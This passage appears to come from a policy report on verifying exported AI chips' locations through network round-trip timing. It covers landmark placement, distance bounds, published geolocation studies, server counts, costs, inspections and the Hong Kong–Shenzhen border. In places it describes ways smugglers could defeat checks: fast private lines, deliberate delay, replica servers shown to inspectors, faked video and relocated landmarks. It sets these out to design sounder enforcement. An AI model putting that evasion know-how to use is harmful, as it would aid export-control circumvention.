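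A planner who chooses fibre speed should also set it slightly above the usual round figure of 200,000 km per second. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) puts the speed of light in the standard type of long-distance fibre at roughly 204,000 km per second, so each millisecond of RTT corresponds to about 102 km. Using 100 km could make the bound up to 2% too short when the cable is almost straight. In the middle case, the correction reduces the landmark's maximum distance only from 160 km to 159 km.

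A planner might instead fit a slower speed to local measurements. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes an established method in which each landmark measures its delays to other landmarks at known distances, and a line through the fastest results becomes the limit. The outline based on IAPS's work proposes a looser limit, a curve that about 95% of the measurements stay within, so about one measurement in twenty breaks it even when nobody is cheating.

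Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, had a much tighter speed limit available. Earlier research had found that all but 0.04% of measured Internet paths were slower than four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, a route stretch of 1.5 would cancel out exactly, leaving a bound of *d* + 67*t*, and a landmark directly behind the chip could be any distance away as long as the overhead was small. But when they tested whether commercial databases had placed Internet addresses in impossible locations, they used the full speed of light in fibre.

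That is the right choice for chips too. The 0.04% describes connections that researchers happened to measure, whereas a smuggler can choose a connection for its speed. Suppose a planner assumes the usual multiplier of 2.1, but a chip 100 km away replies over a private line with a stretch of only 1.2. Ignoring overhead, the RTT is 1.2 ms, and the planner would wrongly conclude that the chip is within 57 km. Assuming fibre speed would give a bound of 120 km, which includes the chip's true location.

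Limits fitted to past measurements can fail even when no one is smuggling chips. When Ye and colleagues used fitted limits to locate 62,930 addresses, the discs for 11% of them had no point in common, so either at least one disc was wrong or the address was in use in more than one place. They attribute many of these failures to connections faster than any between their own 42 servers. The share of addresses whose discs had no common point rose from 7% for those with three or four discs to 36% for those with at least twenty, because each additional disc is another chance for a limit to be too tight.

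Their impossible-location test also allowed an extra 50 to 300 km for uncertainty about where their rented servers were. That margin is too large for a border 10 km away, so a government would need to know the exact position of each landmark it used there. Usual delays still help with planning, because they show what stretch and overhead to expect, but they should not be used to decide whether a chip passes.

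### Two possible results

A check with landmarks in permitted territory should have only two results. A chip is **certified** if it returns a valid signature quickly enough that its disc, or the overlap of several discs, contains no prohibited ground. In every other case, including a slow reply, no reply or a disc that only just touches the border, the result is **cannot tell**.

One fast reading is enough to certify a chip, even after many slow ones, because a signal can't exceed the speed limit by chance. The operator can therefore allow a chip unlimited attempts. Repeated failures are harder to interpret. The outline based on IAPS's work suggests comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the problem persists, so that a brief network fault wouldn't trigger an inspection.

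A certificate covers only the moment of the reply, so the operator has to repeat the check often enough that nobody could move the chip and use it much between checks. The planner can work out in advance which sites cannot get a certificate. If the equipment alone uses up the border gap, every check on an honest chip there will return "cannot tell", and the government should arrange audits for that site before it spends money on another server.

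## What measurements show about landmark density and error

Under the placement rule, one well-connected landmark nearby should be more useful than many distant ones, and published measurements mostly support this. They also show that a location method with a small typical error can still be off by hundreds of kilometres, or leave that much uncertainty, in a minority of cases, which is a serious problem near a border.

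### Three rented chips

The most direct evidence comes from Alpay and Alpay, who tried in June 2026 to confirm the locations of rented AI chips. They used landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network for measuring the Internet. It consists of small devices called probes, which volunteers host, and fewer, better-equipped servers called anchors. The table gives their results at fibre speed, with the first two RTTs calculated from the size of the disc.

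| Chip | Landmarks used | Lowest RTT | Radius of the tightest disc | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GPU in Sofia | 30 anchors | 31.7 ms | 3,168 km | Not given |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 probes or anchors | 3.0 ms | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 probes | 0.79 ms | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site |

The V100 and the B200 make the best comparison because they were located using almost the same number of landmarks. A probe happened to be close to the B200 but not to the V100, so the V100's disc had nearly four times the radius and 14 times the area. If the nearest landmark in each case had been 200 km from prohibited territory, only the B200 would have passed a country test.

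The Sofia result is weaker evidence about density because the method changed along with the number of landmarks. That run used ordinary pings, which network equipment often treats as low priority. The machines hosting the other two chips did not respond to pings, so the landmarks contacted an open port on each machine.

Alpay and Alpay also checked whether the discs ruled out false locations around the world. Even the Sofia measurements ruled out nine, including New York and Tokyo, but left Reykjavik possible, although it is about 3,700 km from Sofia. (The paper gives the score as 9 out of 11, but its table lists ten false sites and Sofia itself.) The V100 and B200 measurements ruled out all 11 false sites. However, this was an easy test. In the Sofia run, New York was 3,158 km outside at least one disc. The list also included no site just across a border from the real one, so even a perfect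 score is not evidence that the method can tell neighbouring countries apart.

The estimated positions are also less useful than they look, because each distance in the last column is measured from the site the provider claimed and equals the estimate's error only if that claim was true. The timing itself guarantees only that the true location is somewhere inside the disc.

The landmarks timed replies from the computer that housed the chip, not signed replies from the chip itself. If signing had added 0.2 ms, the B200's disc would have grown from 79 km to 99 km.

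One more probe answered in the B200 test with an RTT under a millisecond, but its registered position was so far away that the signal would have had to travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to a wrong entry in the register and discarded the reading because it contradicted the other 168. The same mistake could have led a country test that relied on one disc to certify a chip in the wrong country.

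### The 20-mile and 50-mile figures

Public discussion of chip tracking tends to use a single accuracy figure. The most prominent comes from *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report favours timing checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, told Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that he and his colleagues considered only these two methods accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough to qualify.

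Timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET figure that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) took from Tech Times. The article does not give the conditions behind the figure, such as how far the chip was from a server or which signal speed CSET assumed.

The placement rule gives a rough estimate of those conditions. A disc with a 32 km radius, calculated at fibre speed, requires an RTT of about 0.32 ms. With a route stretch of 1.5 and a response overhead of 0.2 ms, the chip could be no more than 8 km from the landmark. If the radius is calculated at vacuum speed instead, the chip would have to be within 1 km. A 20-mile disc is therefore plausible if the nearest landmark is in the same city as the chip, but not if it is in the next city.

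The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a looser figure of about 50 miles (80 km), which is close to the B200 result. Under the same assumptions at fibre speed, the landmark could be 40 km away. The two figures may describe landmarks at different distances. If so, a planner would need to know where the servers were to tell which figure was right.

A country test can work with a border gap smaller than either figure. In the 20-mile example, a landmark 8 km directly inland from the chip could certify it if the border were more than 24 km from the chip. In the 50-mile example, the border would have to be more than 40 km away. Voltgrid News reports that timing cannot reliably tell nearby data centres apart, but this is a problem only for a site test.

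Less is known about the accuracy of Nvidia's own tool. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as comparable to that of other Internet-based services, which could mean almost any level of accuracy, given the range that Alpay and Alpay found. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites a demonstration of timing on Nvidia H100s as evidence that the method is feasible, but a feasible method may not be accurate enough to tell two neighbouring jurisdictions apart. Nvidia said on 30 November that its tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If the company published each site's lowest RTT and distance to the server, planners would learn far more than they can from three rented chips.

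### More landmarks or nearer ones

Researchers have studied the number of landmarks more thoroughly on ordinary computers than on AI chips. In *VerLoc*, Kohls and Diaz (2021) tested a system in which computers on a network locate one another without trusting a central authority. Each computer exchanges timing messages with a random selection of the others, and the system finds the position that best fits the results. They tried it on Nym, a privacy network, and analysed 943 computers in Europe. The median error was 60 km, and increasing the number of reference computers from 40 to 80 changed it by less than half a kilometre.

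In simulations, accuracy improved considerably as the number of references rose from 10 to 80, then levelled off. Kohls and Diaz note that choosing references close to the target and in different directions would have worked better, but they had to choose at random so that dishonest members could not arrange to check one another. A government that controls its landmarks doesn't have this constraint and can use the nearest ones.

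In a larger study of landmark numbers, *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (2024), Cho, Weinberg and colleagues found a similar pattern. They checked the claimed countries of 559 servers belonging to VPN services, which pass a customer's traffic through a computer elsewhere, often in another country. They started with all 780 RIPE Atlas anchors, then tested how many they could remove without changing the results.

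| Landmarks | How the researchers chose them | Results matching those from all 780 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | At random | 90% |
| 50 | At random | 95% |
| 180 | At random | 97.5% |
| 213 | For variety of network operator and location | 99.46% |
| 280 | First 100 at random, the rest for variety | 100% |

Very few landmarks gave most of the benefit, but gaining the last few per cent took hundreds. Random selection matched the full set only when it included every anchor. Spreading landmarks evenly across countries was worse than choosing them at random, probably because it left too few in large countries. Spreading them across cities or network operators was usually better than random selection.

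The study by Cho and colleagues has an important limitation for export enforcement. It accepted an operator's claim about which country a server was in unless a reply arrived too quickly for the claim to be true, so a server just across the border would usually pass. Using fewer landmarks could only make this test more lenient, because each reading removed takes away a possible reason to reject a claim. A test that had to establish which country a chip is in would instead become stricter, since losing a useful landmark would produce more "cannot tell" results but no false certificates.

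Cho and colleagues drew their conclusion about near and far landmarks from earlier work, not from a comparison of their own. That work includes a 2023 study by Darwich and colleagues in which a few nearby landmarks were enough to locate a computer to within tens of kilometres. Cho and colleagues also cite a finding by Candela and colleagues that once a message takes more than 30 ms in one direction, detours and queues tend to affect its travel time more than distance does. A signal in fibre can travel 6,000 km in 30 ms.

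Researchers locating VPN servers did not know which landmarks were near each server, because it could be anywhere in the world. An export regulator can start from the chip's claimed address. If the address is false, landmarks near that address will receive slow replies and the chip will fail the location check.

A landmark's direction also matters. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) measured network delays between about 250 anchors and the computers of 190 volunteers and paid contributors. Most of the resulting discs were so large that discarding them made no difference to the final area. Nearby anchors were more likely to produce a useful disc, but some distant ones removed just as much of the map because they were in the right direction. For the same reason, a landmark inland of a chip is more useful than one beside it.

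### How often neighbouring countries stayed mixed up

Weinberg and colleagues then checked 2,269 servers from seven VPN companies that together claimed equipment in 222 countries and territories. For each server, they first measured delays to three anchors on each continent to identify the server's continent, then to 25 more landmarks chosen at random on that continent. They fitted a separate speed limit to each landmark, capped at fibre speed, and looked for the area where the discs overlapped.

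A claim counted as credible if the whole area was inside the claimed country, false if none of it was, and uncertain if the area covered that country and at least one other. An uncertain result is the closest equivalent to "cannot tell" in a country test. Based on timing, 995 servers, or 44%, were uncertain.

To reduce the number of uncertain cases, Weinberg and colleagues looked for other clues. One area covered parts of both Chile and Argentina, for example, but its only known data centres were in Chile. Such evidence settled 353 cases and left 642 uncertain. It helped less with countries close together, resolving only 23% of the areas that covered several countries on the same continent, compared with 55% of those that spanned more than one continent. It would also be less reliable against smuggling, because a list of known data centres doesn't help if somebody has installed the chips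 in a warehouse that isn't on it.

One group of 20 servers shows how much the choice of landmarks can matter at a border. The servers shared a VPN company and a network operator and had neighbouring Internet addresses, so they were almost certainly in one building. The areas calculated for some servers were entirely in Canada, while those for others extended into the United States. Weinberg and colleagues assigned all 20 to Canada because every area included part of Canada.

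In this case, the size of the area did not correlate with the distance to the nearest landmark. Weinberg and colleagues think this may be because congestion or indirect routes affected some landmarks more than others. No point lay in all 20 areas, so if the servers were together, at least one area must have excluded their true location. A fibre-speed limit would have avoided that mistake but made the discs larger.

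These failure rates don't predict how well a purpose-built network would perform. Weinberg and colleagues chose randomly among landmarks that were scattered around the world for general research. They also had to measure each RTT through the VPN server and subtract the part between that server and their own computer in Frankfurt, which may have added error. A government could place landmarks behind particular borders and time the chips directly. But the results are a reason for caution about relying on existing public landmarks.

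### Median error and the worst case

Half the computers in the Nym test had errors larger than the median of 60 km, so the median alone doesn't show that the method can separate two cities 100 km apart. Kohls and Diaz report a mean error of 178 km, almost three times the median. Since the better half had errors of 60 km or less, the worse half must have averaged at least 296 km.

Some of these errors may come from inaccurate reference locations rather than from the method. The computers' owners supplied these locations, usually as the name of a town, and a few may have been badly wrong. Kohls and Diaz could identify many doubtful cases by checking whether the measured times were consistent with the claimed locations. About two-thirds of the computers passed that check and had a median error of 55 km, compared with 256 km for the rest.

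The simulations did not reproduce these extremes. Their median error, 103 km, was higher than on the real network, but their mean error, 122 km, was lower. This matters because Kohls and Diaz's result for countries, 92% correct across fifteen European states, comes from the simulations. Even if that accuracy held in practice, it would be too low for enforcement, because a check of 100,000 chips would put 8,000 in the wrong country.

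Weinberg and colleagues found a similar gap between typical and extreme results when they tested four methods, three from earlier research and one of their own, on the 190 volunteers and paid contributors. The best method produced an area that included the computer's true location 90% of the time, but about 3% of its areas missed by more than 5,000 km. The more elaborate methods drew smaller areas and missed more often. For one of them, half the areas missed by more than 10,000 km. Many contributors took the measurements through a web page on Windows, which added a lot of noise, and the elaborate methods treated that noise as information about distance.

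Weinberg and colleagues then changed the best method so that it discarded any disc that conflicted with a larger one drawn at fibre speed. After this change, every area included the true location. The areas had to be large enough for that, which is one reason so many VPN servers had more than one possible country.

An average error therefore combines estimates that put a chip in the wrong place with discs too large to be useful. The country test avoids wrong locations but leaves some discs too large to be useful. For planning, the useful statistic is the share of honest sites where the distance bound is smaller than the landmark's distance from prohibited ground. If a landmark is 100 km from the border and the median bound is 60 km, at least half the sites pass, but the median doesn't show how many of the others have bounds above 100 km. A planner also needs each site's own bound, especially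 the largest ones.

When Weinberg and colleagues compared anchors with one another, a few fibre-speed discs were too small to reach a nearby anchor. The signals cannot have exceeded the speed of light in fibre, so the likely causes are slightly wrong coordinates or the rounding of that speed to 200 km per millisecond. An error of a few kilometres doesn't matter when telling continents apart, but it could change the result of a test where the border gap is 10 km.

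Nobody was trying to tamper with the timing in any of these experiments. Alpay and Alpay limit their conclusions to cooperative hosts, and the Nym computers took part voluntarily. The VPN companies had a commercial reason to exaggerate how many countries they served, but Weinberg and colleagues saw no particular reason for them to tamper with the timing. Deliberate delay would make the estimated positions much less accurate. The discs would still contain the chips, but a smaller share of chips would pass if owners refused to cooperate or gave the checks a slow connection.

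### Carrying the results over to Asia

Much of this evidence comes from places with unusually good networks. Of the 780 anchors in Cho and colleagues' study, 438 were in Europe and 122 in Asia, although Asia has more than four times Europe's area. Kohls and Diaz analysed only European computers. Slow local links and long detours are more common outside Europe and North America, according to research cited by Cho and colleagues, so the same landmark spacing would probably give larger discs there.

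In parts of southern Africa and the Pacific, Weinberg and colleagues noticed that their method confused some countries with places much farther away than their neighbours, perhaps because the neighbours had no direct connection and exchanged traffic through a distant hub. They also cite several studies in which simple distance limits worked better than sophisticated models in China, where congestion may have been severe. This is another reason to use a fixed physical speed in China rather than one fitted to European data.

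East Asia also has good long-distance routes. The lowest Taipei–Tokyo reading from Hatsnet was only 1.5 times the minimum possible in fibre. But that is one route between two major cities, and the IAPS example of Seoul and Shanghai shows that a much shorter route can be slow. Routes vary too much for a regional average to help much in placing a server.

A planner can make a first check of local conditions without installing anything, because RIPE Atlas anchors continuously measure delays to one another and the results are public. For each pair of anchors near a border, the planner can divide the fibre-speed bound by the true distance. A ratio of 1.5 would support the assumption in the earlier examples, while a ratio of 10 would suggest that the networks exchange traffic far away.

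One day of readings may be enough for this first look. Cho and colleagues found that the lowest RTTs between anchors in any hour of the day had a correlation of at least 99.5% with those in any other hour. But that figure covers pairs all over the world, with RTTs that differ by hundreds of milliseconds, so it could stay very high even if individual readings shifted by a millisecond. A shift of that size would change a fibre-speed bound by 100 km, so close to a border the planner should collect readings for longer and look at each pair separately.

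Results from the anchors are probably optimistic, since Weinberg and colleagues note that anchors tend to have faster, less congested connections than is typical for their area. If two anchors cannot get a small enough bound, a chip in an ordinary data centre nearby is unlikely to do better without a new connection. Even if they can, the planner still has to test the data centre itself, with the chip signing its replies.

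## Choosing the sites and counting the servers

With the placement rule and some local delay measurements, a planner can start choosing actual buildings. The work goes in this order:

1. List the places where chips are allowed to be, with the border gap of each.
2. List the buildings that could host a landmark.
3. Measure the lowest RTT between every host and every site.
4. Mark which hosts can certify which sites.
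5. Pick the fewest hosts that cover all the sites.

### Listing the sites and the hosts

A site's border gap depends on the chip's licence as well as the map, so a building that holds chips under different licences needs more than one entry.

BIS has no reliable list of where exported chips are. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, but until one exists, the planner has to work from licence applications and the addresses that data-centre companies publish. IAPS suggests leaving out areas that are unlikely to contain large clusters, and the outline based on IAPS's work would start with the countries that legally import the most chips. If a chip is in a place the planner overlooked, the check returns "cannot tell" until somebody adds a server or sends an inspector.

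Four kinds of site can host a landmark. A cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company runs in one area, is the easiest, because anyone can rent a server there within minutes. But the buildings in a region may be tens of kilometres apart, and the customer may not know which one holds the server, so near a border it is safer to rent space in a particular rack. An internet exchange, where many networks meet to swap traffic, usually has short routes to local data centres. So does a carrier building, where telephone and cable companies end their long-distance lines and rent space to one another. The chip owner's own data centre has the shortest route, but the owner has physical access to the equipment.

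The planner must also confirm where each host really is. Alpay and Alpay found one impossible address among 169 probes. A visit is the most reliable check, but the hosts can also measure round-trip times to one another. If two servers have registered addresses 500 km apart and the timing shows they are at most 300 km apart, at least one address is wrong.

Public measurements of the delays between RIPE Atlas anchors can help the planner decide which buildings to rent space in. Cho and colleagues used anchors in 481 cities, 71 of them in Asia.

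### Marking who can certify whom

A host's distance from prohibited ground sets its time limit. At fibre speed, a host 150 km from that ground can certify any site whose lowest round-trip time (RTT) to the host is below 1.5 ms. The planner should measure RTT with signed replies from a chip of the right model, or at least add the expected signing time to an ordinary ping. The planner should not count on a pairing of host and site that is under the limit by only a few hundredths of a millisecond.

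One survey of network delays is not enough, because a network company can reroute its traffic without telling anybody. Cho and colleagues cite research in which the typical delay on a long-distance route stayed stable for only hours or days. A planner should measure for several weeks before signing a lease and keep measuring afterwards.

The table shows an invented country with prohibited ground along a straight northern border. The country has six data centres, A to F, from west to east. Most routes have a stretch of 1.5, and all have an overhead of 0.1 ms. RTTs are in milliseconds, and those in bold are below the host's limit.

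| Site and border gap | West exchange (limit 1.7) | Central carrier building (limit 2.2) | East exchange (limit 1.6) | Cloud region (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 120 km | **1.2** | 2.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| B, 150 km | **0.4** | **1.6** | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| C, 100 km | **1.4** | **2.0** | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| D, 110 km | 2.0 | **1.8** | **1.3** | **1.1** |
| E, 140 km | 2.5 | **1.8** | **0.4** | 6.6 |
| F, 100 km | 3.6 | 2.8 | **1.3** | 7.1 |

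An RTT of 2.0 ms from the central carrier building is enough to certify site C, but an RTT of 2.1 ms from the east exchange is not. The carrier building is 220 km from the border and the exchange is only 160 km from it, so a slower reply is enough to certify a site from the carrier building.

### Picking the fewest hosts

This last step is a set-cover problem, which means choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item. Here the items are data centres, and each host's set is the data centres it can certify.

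Four hosts give only 15 combinations to try, but forty give about a trillion, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. Planners usually begin with the greedy method, in which they choose the host that certifies the most sites, cross those sites off, and repeat with the remaining sites until none are left.

In the example, the greedy method first picks the central carrier building, which certifies B, C, D and E. It then adds the west exchange, which A needs, and the east exchange, which F needs, for a total of three servers. But the two exchanges certify all six sites between them, so the carrier building is unnecessary. The greedy method keeps it because it never removes a host it has chosen. A simple remedy is to go back through the chosen hosts and drop any whose sites the others cover, which gives the two-server answer here but won't always find the smallest set.

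For 100 sites, the greedy method could in theory choose about five times as many hosts as necessary. Results that bad are rare, and for a few dozen hosts optimisation software can often find the minimum. If the budget allows only a fixed number of servers, the planner can count chips instead of sites at each step. The greedy method then covers at least 63% as many chips as the best possible choice of that many servers.

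Two refinements make the answer more realistic. If the overlap of two discs clears a site that neither disc clears alone, the planner can add the pair to the table as one more option, counted as two servers. The planner can also require two hosts for every site, to protect against a faulty landmark. That is impossible in the example because only one host can certify A and only one can certify F, so the planner would have to look for new buildings in the west and the east.

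Cho and colleagues also used a greedy method, but at each step they added the landmark farthest from those already chosen. They ended up with 280 landmarks. An export regulator should need far fewer, partly because it can count the sites that each host certifies.

### Why the nearest building may be the wrong one

The cloud region in the example is about 50 km from site C, closer than any other host. Over an ordinary direct route, the RTT would be about 0.9 ms and C would pass easily. The actual RTT is 6.2 ms because the cloud company carries traffic over its own private network and hands it to C's Internet provider only in a city about 300 km away. Site D passes because its owner has a direct line to the cloud region.

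This is why the outline based on IAPS's work favours data centres that connect directly to local Internet providers, especially those that serve the chips' owners, over data centres on a private backbone. It also warns that providers in places with less developed networks may send even domestic traffic through another country. A map can't show these detours or whether a data centre is on a private backbone.

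Choosing hosts for variety in network delay is not a good substitute for measuring each pair. Cho and colleagues found that it generally worked less well than choosing for variety in geographical distance. They point out that a landmark that appears distant on the network may have slow connections to everything.

When a well-placed building has a bad route, the planner can buy a second connection there from the site's own Internet provider, move the server to a building where the two networks meet, or lease a private fibre. IAPS put the price of leasing one fibre at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a 20 km link would cost between about $15,000 and $224,000 a year. IAPS estimated the running cost of a landmark at no more than $6,500. It usually makes sense to try moving the server first and to lease a fibre only for a large site that has no other way to pass.

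### How many servers the world needs

IAPS estimated that at most several dozen landmarks would be needed to check that chips are not in restricted countries. It suggested several landmarks each in North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which it considered far from restricted countries such as China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, it suggested one landmark for each major city or subregion. IAPS called these suggestions initial investigations and left mapping the landmarks for later work.

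The placement rule supports the low server counts for distant regions. Sydney is more than 6,500 km from any country where US rules prohibit the chips. With a stretch of 1.5 and an overhead of 1 ms, a chip in Perth, 3,290 km from Sydney, would have a distance bound of about 5,000 km. This is less than 6,500 km, so one server in Sydney could certify chips as far away as Perth.

Western Europe needs a few more servers. Frankfurt is about 890 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. With a stretch of 1.5 and an overhead of 0.5 ms, a landmark there could certify chips up to 560 km away, assuming signals travel no faster than light in fibre. That range includes Paris, Amsterdam, Zurich and Milan but not London or Madrid. If signals could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the range would fall to about 360 km, and Paris and Milan would need their own servers.

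One landmark per city is a reasonable rule for a city like Tokyo, where a 200 km disc contains only Japan and sea. It is less reliable for a large city close to a border. If a chip is 40 km from the border and the overhead is 0.2 ms, a landmark directly behind the chip, on the side away from the border, can be up to 40 km from it, but a landmark beside the chip, at the same distance from the border, has to be within 13 km. Data centres on opposite sides of such a city may therefore need separate servers.

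IAPS's regional list also leaves out India and the Gulf, where companies have since planned some very large AI data centres. No complete public list shows where exported AI chips are, so the trial count below uses well-known data-centre cities, with one server in each. The count omits the United States because chips there have not been exported.

| Region | Cities | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Latin America | Toronto, Vancouver, Querétaro, São Paulo, Santiago | 5 |
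| Western Europe | Frankfurt, London, Madrid, Milan | 4 |
| Northern and Eastern Europe | Oslo, Stockholm, Helsinki, Vilnius, Warsaw, Bucharest | 6 |
| East Asia | Tokyo, Osaka, Sapporo, Seoul, Busan, Taipei, Taichung, Kaohsiung | 8 |
| Southeast Asia | Singapore, Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok, Jakarta, Manila | 6 |
| India | Mumbai, Chennai, Hyderabad, Delhi | 4 |
| The Gulf | Abu Dhabi, Riyadh | 2 |
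| Africa | Johannesburg, Nairobi, Lagos | 3 |
| Australia and New Zealand | Sydney, Perth, Auckland | 3 |
| Total | | 41 |

A total of 41 fits "several dozen", but it is closer to a minimum than to the maximum implied by IAPS's "at most". It is enough only if every city has one building with good routes to all the local data centres. A second server in each city, in case the first fails, would bring the total to 82. Adding three more in each of ten cities near difficult borders would make 112. The planner could need fewer servers in some places, since one in Singapore might cover Johor Bahru if the networks connect directly.

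Networks that have to locate any Internet address in the world are much larger. Donnini reports in *ProbeNet Q2 2026 Expansion* that IPinfo, which sells location data for Internet addresses, had 1,363 measuring points in 167 countries and territories. The outline based on IAPS's work cites a test that used 450 landmarks in the United States alone to locate computers to within about 100 km. An export regulator needs neither that reach nor that precision in most places, so these numbers are no reason to doubt IAPS's estimate.

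IPinfo's experience is more useful as a guide to upkeep. In one quarter of 2026 it added 89 points and retired 82, about 6% of the network. Many of the retired points were surplus ones in European hubs, and others were no longer reliable enough. At the same rate, a network of 41 landmarks would lose two or three every quarter, and each replacement would need a new survey. A landmark that is the only one able to certify a site is also much harder to replace than a surplus server in a European hub.

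### What the network would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. It tentatively priced each server at $1,500 to $3,000 for installation, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. At those prices, the 41 servers in the trial count would cost between about $310,000 and $920,000 over three years, which is consistent with IAPS's estimate. A network of 112 would cost between $840,000 and $2.5 million over the same period.

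Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the landmark network much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' firmware (their built-in software). They cite the 2024 IAPS report for these costs, although its own total was far lower. More servers alone can hardly explain the difference, since $2.5 million a year would pay for about 385 of them even at IAPS's highest running cost.

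Staff costs may account for much of the gap. IAPS's price per server doesn't appear to include engineers to keep the network secure or people to follow up on failed checks, and a system that BIS relied on for enforcement would need both. The higher range is therefore safer for budgeting, while IAPS's prices are better for deciding whether to add another server.

Even the higher range is small compared with the value of the chips. It comes to $25 to $125 per chip per year when spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's tool covered in November 2026, while a single advanced chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. If BIS paid for the network itself, the top of that range, $12.5 million, would be less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the chip companies set up the servers instead.

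CSET concluded in 2026 that governments could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what timing checks and physical inspections would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method would find. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This is probably partly because a landmark can time thousands of chips for little more than the cost of timing one, whereas an inspector has to make another trip for every extra building.

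That result is a good argument for making timing the default, but some sites will still need another method.

### Sites that no outside landmark can certify

When every host fails at a site, the planner needs to know whether the route or the chip's own response time is the cause. If it is the route, a landmark inside the building may help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI hardware that can prove facts about itself to outsiders, notes that a landmark very close to the chip can locate it very precisely. The landmark could be another device of the same secure type.

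Even with a landmark in the same building as the chip, a response overhead of 0.2 ms gives a bound of 20 km at fibre speed or 30 km at vacuum speed. Such a landmark could therefore confirm which side of the border a badly connected site is on if the site is 40 km from the border, but not if it is 10 km away, unless the chip replied faster.

The owner could also move the landmark along with the chips. Timing that landmark from a second one farther inland would not necessarily rule this out, because the two distance bounds add up. Suppose the inland landmark is 80 km from prohibited ground, and timing shows that the landmark in the building is at most 65 km away from it. A chip within 30 km of the landmark in the building could then be up to 95 km from the inland landmark, which is far enough to be across the border.

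Something other than timing has to confirm that the landmark is in the building. An inspector could install it, seal it and return periodically to check the seal. The outline based on IAPS's work suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, at data centres near borders. The owner would have to install an antenna. IAPS is more cautious and warns that even encrypted signals might be vulnerable to replay, in which somebody records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it.

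If the chip itself replies too slowly, a government can fall back on inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe inspectors visiting sites to compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. They also describe how inspectors can be deceived. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels, after the real servers had gone to China. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works. Better still, they can ask a running chip to sign a challenge while they are in the room, which proves its identity without precise timing.

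Video is cheaper but easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest either fixed cameras, each in view of another that would record any tampering, or live walkthroughs in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. They rate both as moderately effective and warn that AI can now generate a false video feed in real time. Still, inspectors could use video between visits to decide which sites to return to first.

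Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners, without warning, to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This would not disrupt data centres much, since they already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, partly because the short deadline helps show that the chip was already in the country. But that reasoning is weakest at the sites where landmarks fail, because a smuggler could bring a chip back from a prohibited jurisdiction an hour's drive away and still meet the deadline.

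A site very near a border may therefore need regular visits for as long as it holds controlled chips. A government can avoid some of that expense by testing new data centres before the chips arrive. The operator could put one chip of the right model in the building for a few weeks, under supervision, and time its replies to the nearest landmarks. If the site fails, the regulator could require a better connection, budget for inspections or ask the company to build farther inland.

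## Hong Kong and Shenzhen

In the north of Hong Kong, only the narrow Shenzhen River separates new data-centre land from Shenzhen, a mainland city of more than 17 million people. US rules prohibit advanced chips on both sides, so nobody currently needs to tell the two cities apart by timing. But a future administration could restore Hong Kong's separate treatment, and the case also illustrates what timing can do where two dense cities meet. The distances and limits for Hong Kong sites below assume that the US permits the chips in Hong Kong but not on the mainland.

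### From the data centres to the river

Most of Hong Kong's large data centres are well south of the river. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Hong Kong* includes sites at Tseung Kwan O, on the south-east coast, and Fo Tan, in the new town of Sha Tin. XLC offers space in Kwai Chung, another established data centre district near the container port. The table gives approximate straight-line distances and the longest RTT that a landmark beside the chip could accept.

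| District | Distance to Shenzhen | RTT limit at fibre speed | RTT limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseung Kwan O | 29 km | 0.29 ms | 0.19 ms |
| Kwai Chung | 17 km | 0.17 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Fo Tan | 17 km | 0.17 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Sandy Ridge (planned) | 0.5 km | 0.005 ms | 0.003 ms |

Sandy Ridge is a hillside beside a cemetery. The Town Planning Board's *Proposed Amendments to the Approved Man Kam To Outline Zoning Plan* (2024) describes the site as "adjacent to Shenzhen River", with the towers of Shenzhen's Luohu district on the far bank. A later enlargement, mostly on the northern edge, brought the site slightly closer to the river, according to the Board's *Draft Man Kam To Outline Zoning Plan No. S/NE-MKT/6* (2025).

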